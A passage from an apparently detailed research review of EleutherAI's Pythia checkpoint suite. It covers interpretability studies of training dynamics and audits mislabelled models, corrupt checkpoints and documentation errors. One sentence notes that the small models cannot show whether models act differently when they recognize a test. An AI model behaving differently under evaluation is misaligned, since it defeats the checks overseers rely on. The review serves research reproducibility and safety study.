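Gender bias scores varied widely between seeds. Van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues attribute this more to unreliable tests than to real differences in bias, which gives more reason to doubt the pronoun experiment's measurements. The comparison was still fair because the altered and original models shared a seed, but another seed might give an effect of a different size. The new runs only include models up to 410M parameters, so they cannot show whether the 6.9B model's reversal or the term-frequency pattern would recur.

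### Following a mechanism as it forms

Researchers have also used the checkpoints to track how parts of a model develop particular functions. In *Start Making Sense(s)*, Rivière and Trott (2025) studied how models distinguish the meanings of an ambiguous word, such as "lamb" in "marinated lamb" and "friendly lamb". Attention heads are the components that determine which earlier words a model draws on. Rivière and Trott looked for heads that linked the ambiguous word to the clue before it.

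They measured success by comparing the model's internal representations of the word in pairs of sentences with people's judgments of how related the word's meanings were. The final 14M model accounted for 15% of the variation in those judgments and the 410M model for 52%. Performance rose sharply around steps 1,000 and 2,000. In the 14M model, two heads in one layer began to attend to the clue words around the same time.

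Timing alone could be a coincidence, so Rivière and Trott disabled the heads they had identified. This made the models worse at separating the meanings, especially the 14M model. The 14M model's heads often failed when the clue moved or became a different part of speech, while several heads in the 410M model still worked. The researchers also repeated their analysis of the 14M model's development with its other seeds.

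*Learning to Read Out* (He, Shen and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason for caution about dating an ability from a model's answers. The paper studies the readout, the table of weights that turns a model's final internal state into a score for every possible next token. By step 512, a simple classifier could tell almost without error from the 6.9B model's internal state whether a sentence's subject was singular or plural, but the model was still choosing between verb forms such as "is" and "are" at chance. The internal state contained the information before the readout could turn it into correct answers.

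To test a cause, He and colleagues then trained new 31M models on the first 10 billion tokens of Pythia's data, in the published order, and varied how fast the readout learned. When the readout learned faster, it developed earlier and the gap closed sooner, with little effect on the models' final error. A jump in accuracy early in training, such as the one *PolyPythias* reports near step 1,000, may therefore partly reflect a change in the readout.

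Such work matters for safety if it helps developers foresee or prevent unwanted behaviour. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of interpretability for AI safety, lists forecasting a model's behaviour and intervening in its training among the uses of research on how models learn. The Pythia studies supply methods for this, but they have mostly tracked grammar, word meanings and simple tasks.

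### Why researchers still choose Pythia

Newer open suites offer stronger models, but their checkpoints do not suit every study. He and colleagues needed many checkpoints around step 1,000 and a vocabulary that stayed the same throughout. They chose Pythia because it met these needs and because its sizes share a data order and a separate readout table. Their reasons for passing over some of the alternatives were practical:

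| Suite | Reason for not using it |
|---|---|
| Olmo 3 | No checkpoint from the main training stage between steps 0 and 1,000 |
| LLM360 Amber | Checkpoints numbered from 0 to 359 instead of by training step |
| LLM360 Crystal | Files divided by training phase, custom loading, and a mixture of code and other data |
| TinyLlama | First intermediate checkpoint at step 5,000 |
| SmolLM3 | One checkpoint every 40,000 steps, or about 94 billion tokens |

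These objections matter most for research on early training. Someone studying later stages, or how a model learns to follow instructions, would have less reason to prefer Pythia. Pythia's extra seeds are another reason to use it. *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations* (2026) compares pairs of Pythia models that differ only in seed, at five sizes and 29 points in training.

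He and colleagues used OLMo 2 to check their results on a different model family. Pythia's readout changed most between 0.4% and 1.1% of the way through training. In the 7B OLMo 2 model, the change peaked at 1% to 3%, but the peak was not clearly distinguishable from chance. The broad pattern may carry over to other models, but the evidence is much weaker than for Pythia.

### What small base models cannot show

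Some findings do not hold even across Pythia sizes. *The Ignition Index* (2026) reports an abrupt change at step 256 in its measure of the 410M model's internal representations, but no significant change in the 1.4B model. The *PolyPythias* runs below 410M also lost accuracy partway through training, which earlier researchers had linked to the limited capacity of small models. The readout's share of the parameters differs too, from about 42% in the 31M models that He and colleagues trained to only about 10% in Pythia-1B.

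Pythia differs far more from the leading systems of 2026, which developers train to follow instructions, reason through problems and carry out long tasks with software tools. Pythia's checkpoints don't cover that later training, so researchers cannot use them to study how it changes behaviour, whether models act differently when they recognize a test, or how models pursue a goal over many steps. Researchers can fine-tune Pythia to imitate some of these conditions, but a small model may fail to show a dangerous behaviour because it lacks the ability.

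Barez and colleagues warn that the gap between what models can do and what people understand about them may widen as models grow. Pythia lets researchers develop methods and find candidate explanations with little compute. They still have to test those explanations on larger models, often without the checkpoints and training data that made the original work possible.

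## Do the released models match their documentation?

EleutherAI writes in the Pythia cards that "All models were trained on the exact same data, in the exact same order." Half the suite used deduplicated text, so the claim can only hold within each half, where it is right for most models. Provenance tests by Kuditipudi and colleagues support it, because they found a slight trace of data order that would be hard to explain if the published order were wrong.

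Several models and files do not match their descriptions. EleutherAI disclosed some of these mismatches, and users found others, in some cases years later.

### Corrections EleutherAI announced

On 20 January 2023 EleutherAI renamed the models so that the names would reflect parameter counts that include both embedding tables:

| Old name | 19M | 125M | 350M | 800M | 1.3B | 2.7B | 6.7B | 13B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
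| New name | 70M | 160M | 410M | 1B | 1.4B | 2.8B | 6.9B | 12B |

EleutherAI found that a typo had made one model smaller than intended, and replaced that model. It also renamed models, which mainly matters to people reading early papers, where "Pythia 1.3B" means today's 1.4B model.

The March retraining was a larger correction, because the v0 models had used different batch sizes and learning-rate schedules, which weakened comparisons between model sizes. Biderman and colleagues reran all the paper's analyses on the new models and report that the changes did not significantly affect the findings.

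EleutherAI gave the new weights the existing names and kept the old weights online under names ending in "v0". A script that loaded `EleutherAI/pythia-1.4b` in February 2023 would therefore have loaded a different model in April. Anyone repeating a study from early 2023 needs to know when the original researchers downloaded the weights.

Three v0 models (160M, 410M and 1.4B) used batches twice as large as the others, so they needed only half as many steps to process the same amount of text. They trained for 71,500 steps of 4,194,304 tokens each, or 299,892,736,000 tokens in total.

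EleutherAI saved these three v0 models every 500 steps, then doubled the step numbers in the checkpoint names so that the same name would correspond to the same amount of training text at every model size. The v0 checkpoint `step1000` of the 1.4B model therefore comes from step 500. The renaming would mislead someone studying the effect of each weight update in v0, but not someone comparing models by how much text they had processed. The checkpoint names in the current suite use the actual step numbers.

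### Settings that differ between sizes

Biderman and colleagues list only fp16 as the number format in their table of training settings. According to the README copy at Ecosyste.ms, EleutherAI trained the standard 1B model in bf16 instead, because in fp16 its training error jumped late in the run and did not recover. Both are 16-bit formats, but bf16 covers a much wider range of values with less precision.

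The exception could affect studies that compare numerical details, such as unusually large weights, between the 1B model and other sizes. The README names only the standard 1B model, so the two 1B models may differ in format as well as in data. Studies that follow the standard 1B model through its own training are unaffected.

The paper's table gives one rule for the typical size of the random starting weights in all the models. *Pythia: what the released paths let us see*, an unsigned page on the website *Pythia Paths*, states that the settings files for the two largest models, 6.9B and 12B, left out an initialization value, so these models started from a different rule. The page cites issue 135 in the project's GitHub repository.

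*A Two-Parameter Weibull Framework for Diagnosing Transformer Weight Distributions* (2026) confirms this for the 6.9B model from the weights themselves. The study compared weights on the input side of each layer's components with those on the output side. In a model with L layers, the starting ratio between their typical sizes was:

- L/√10 for the 70M, 160M, 410M and 1B models
- √(2L) for the 6.9B model

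The 6.9B model, which has 32 layers, started with a ratio of 8, while the smaller models' rule would have given about 10.1. The measured weights matched these formulas to within 0.13%. The study did not include the 12B model, so the only evidence for that model comes from *Pythia Paths* and the issue it cites.

The fault matters most when comparing the two largest models with the rest early in training, for instance to see when an ability first appears. By the end of training, the 6.9B model's ratios had fallen to between about 1.1 and 1.3, close to those of the smaller models, though the different start could still have had other lasting effects. Comparisons between checkpoints of the same model are safe. In July 2026, EleutherAI's card for *Pythia-14M-deduped*, a small later model, still listed only the same four changes from v0 and did not mention initialization.

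### Mislabelled models in the seed comparisons

EleutherAI added the 14M and 31M models in November 2023. In the README, it labelled them "Standard" and said it planned to train deduplicated versions later. *Pythia Paths* reports that both models had already been trained on the deduplicated Pile. In late February 2026, EleutherAI moved them to repositories with "deduped" in the name and put standard models in their place.

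EleutherAI's pages confirm most of this. The *Pythia-14M-deduped* card says the model was trained on deduplicated data. EleutherAI's PolyPythias collection lists the nine extra seeds alongside deduplicated models at 14M and 31M and standard models at the other three sizes. The card also says no standard 14M model exists, which conflicts with the account in *Pythia Paths*, which links to a specific version of that model's card. The deduplicated card's statement is probably out of date.

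The mix-up affects the PolyPythias study of training seeds, which treats the original model at each size as one of ten runs that differ only in seed. *Pythia Paths* traced the study's saved results for the original 14M and 31M models to the deduplicated versions, while the nine new seeds at each size had used the standard Pile. A difference between the original and a new seed at those sizes could therefore come from the training data rather than the seed. The problem is limited to two of the fifty runs. It does not affect comparisons among the nine new seeds or any results at 70M, 160M and 410M.

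Other researchers relied on the same label. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (2025) also counts the original 14M and 31M models among ten seeds, so it probably has the same problem. *The Garden of Forking Paths* (2024) compared 14M and 31M models labelled as standard with larger deduplicated ones, and found similar behaviour despite the supposed difference in data. If all of these models were trained on deduplicated data, the similarity is not evidence about the effect of deduplication.

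The PolyPythias collection has a second labelling problem, which affects three 160M models that are supposed to differ from the original only in their starting weights. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) report in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* that these models vary neither the starting weights nor the data order. Someone who trusted the labels could wrongly conclude that starting weights hardly matter. The report is more credible because one of the paper's co-authors is at EleutherAI. In July 2026, the collection's notes still gave the original description.

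### Stray and missing checkpoints

Wang, Tang and Qi (2026), in *Measuring Structured Predictability in Neural Training Dynamics*, found that one checkpoint of the 1B model, `step116000`, contains the wrong weights. The checkpoints at steps 115,000 and 117,000 are nearly the same, as one would expect so late in training, but `step116000` does not match either. Wang and colleagues conclude that it came from a different training run. It is also the only 1B checkpoint that EleutherAI exported with different software.

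A Hugging Face forum thread, *Step 51000 for pythia-12b missing*, may explain how this happened. A user reported that weights were missing for `step116000` of the 1B model and for ten checkpoints of the 12B model. A project member replied that the 12B files were now online and that the 1B file would follow. A file added separately could easily have come from the wrong run, although this connection appears in neither source.

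The fault is easy to work around because it affects only one of the model's 154 checkpoints. It would look like a sudden jump in any graph of the 1B model's late training. It also spoils measurements that use several neighbouring checkpoints, so Wang and colleagues excluded any measurement whose time window included step 116,000. The fault does not affect the finished model or the public training logs, which come from the original run.

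*Pythia Paths* describes a smaller mismatch. According to EleutherAI's cards, the finished model corresponds exactly to the branch `step143000`. For the deduplicated 70M model, the two have identical files in one format but not in another. Converting the files could cause this without changing any weights. Researchers who need to repeat a result exactly should still record the file version, because a branch name can later point to a different one.

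The released files include more optimizer states than the documentation describes. EleutherAI had said that it uploaded only the final step's state, but *Pythia Paths* found that many earlier ones are now available too. These help anyone who wants to resume training partway through, though their naming and coverage are inconsistent. Nobody has shown that a resumed run exactly matches the original.

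### Which data trained the 2.8B deduplicated model?

The most serious doubt about the data concerns the deduplicated 2.8B model, since Kuditipudi and colleagues' tests suggest that EleutherAI trained it on the standard Pile. *Learning (to reproduce Pythia 2.8b) pretraining*, an undated page on a personal website, describes an attempt to check by retraining:

1. Load the model's published starting weights, so that differences in initialization cannot matter.
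2. Train on the standard Pile with the original software, and separately on the deduplicated Pile.
3. Measure how far each result is from the checkpoint that EleutherAI published.

The main measure was the L2 distance, which is the square root of the sum of the squared differences between corresponding weights. Identical models have a distance of zero. As a control, the author made the same comparison with the deduplicated 70M model, whose training data nobody had questioned.

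| Published model | Condition | Distance after standard Pile | Distance after deduplicated Pile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.8B deduplicated | 8 small batches per processor | 2.36 | 2.63 |
| 2.8B deduplicated | 16 small batches per processor | 2.72 | 3.00 |
| 2.8B deduplicated | 32 small batches per processor | 3.75 | 3.93 |
| 70M deduplicated | Step 128 | 5.06 | 3.89 |
| 70M deduplicated | Step 512 | 42.33 | 38.11 |
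| 70M deduplicated | Step 1,000 | 121.67 | 113.34 |

Distances can only be compared within a row, because the models differ in size and the distance grows during training. In every condition, the 2.8B model was closer to the published weights after training on the standard Pile than on the deduplicated Pile. The 70M model was closer after training on the deduplicated Pile, consistent with its label.

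The author calls this "convincing but not conclusive" because no run reproduced the published weights exactly. EleutherAI used 64 processors, each handling one small batch per step. The author had at most 16, so each processed several small batches before the program combined their results. Computers round off when they add, so grouping the sums differently changes the weights slightly, and the differences build up over training. The author got this explanation from the chatbot Claude and did not test it directly, but it fits the table, where fewer small batches per processor always gave a closer match.

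Varying the processor type, the software versions or the attention method changed the distance by at most 0.03. The gap between the two datasets was 0.18 to 0.28, so these factors are unlikely to explain it.

Some other results call for more caution. In a test on the 70M model, the author fed in the deduplicated text in two different orders and got almost the same distance at step 128 (3.89 and 3.93). If the order of the text affects this distance so little, the distance can identify training data only roughly. Tang and colleagues found that a rerun of the 160M model with the same code did not closely match the original.

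The author's last check compared the suspect model with the two v0 models of the same size. The suspect model was closer to the standard v0 model at all four checkpoints tested, but the author describes this signal as extremely noisy. At step 64,000, for example, the two v0 models resembled each other more than either resembled the suspect model.

The mislabelling is still very likely, because two quite different methods, retraining and the statistical test by Kuditipudi and colleagues, both support it. Two EleutherAI researchers helped with the reproduction, but EleutherAI does not appear to have confirmed the result in its documentation.

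If the result is right, studies of deduplication should leave out the 2.8B size, and studies of this model should not trace its behaviour to the deduplicated text. The pronoun experiment is unaffected because it did not use a 2.8B model. Studies of how the model's internal mechanisms develop can continue if they do not depend on which text the model saw.

### Copies in place of the standard 2.8B model

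While choosing a starting point, the same author found that the files for the standard 2.8B model were corrupt. Hugging Face held each checkpoint in several formats, and the fault depended on the format:

- In two formats, every checkpoint contained the same weights, which were nearly identical to those of the finished deduplicated model.
- In the third, which splits the weights across several files, each checkpoint was a copy of the deduplicated model at the same step.

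A researcher tracking the model over time could therefore find no change. Someone comparing the two 2.8B models could find that deduplication had no effect, because both names led to the same weights. If the deduplicated model used the standard Pile, the copies in the third format would be correctly labelled by accident.

According to the author's postscript, EleutherAI is fixing the files, but there is no public confirmation that it has finished. Until there is, users should check that the weights differ between two distant checkpoints, and between the standard and deduplicated models at the same step.

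The v0 version of the standard 2.8B model showed no such problem and is a reasonable substitute for many purposes. It was trained with the batch size and learning-rate schedule that EleutherAI later adopted for every model, but it lacks the eleven earliest checkpoints.

### Can researchers still get the Pile?

Biderman and colleagues described the Pile as "freely and publicly available" in 2023, but some of its text is under copyright, and rights holders have objected to its distribution. In the July 2026 copy of the *Pythia-14M-deduped* card, EleutherAI still says people can download the Pile from its official website or a community mirror. That wording goes back to the v0 cards, so it is weak evidence that the links still work or lead to the complete dataset.

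The tokenized files on Hugging Face matter most for Pythia, and researchers were still using this data in 2026. Tang and colleagues retrained models on it in the original order, as did He and colleagues. Some researchers therefore have the files, including a team with a member at EleutherAI, but a newcomer may not be able to get them all.

Tokenizing the text does not avoid the copyright problem, since anyone with the tokenizer can turn the tokens back into the original words. A successful complaint against the Pile could apply to the tokenized files too. EleutherAI publishes a checksum, a short code computed from a file's contents, for the full deduplicated file. Someone who gets that file from another source can use the checksum to confirm that it is unchanged.

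The claim that the training data was public was therefore fair in 2023 but is less certain now. Losing access to the data would hurt studies that trace a model's behaviour to particular texts, count terms or resume training on altered data. Researchers could still study how the weights and abilities change between checkpoints, which requires only the models.
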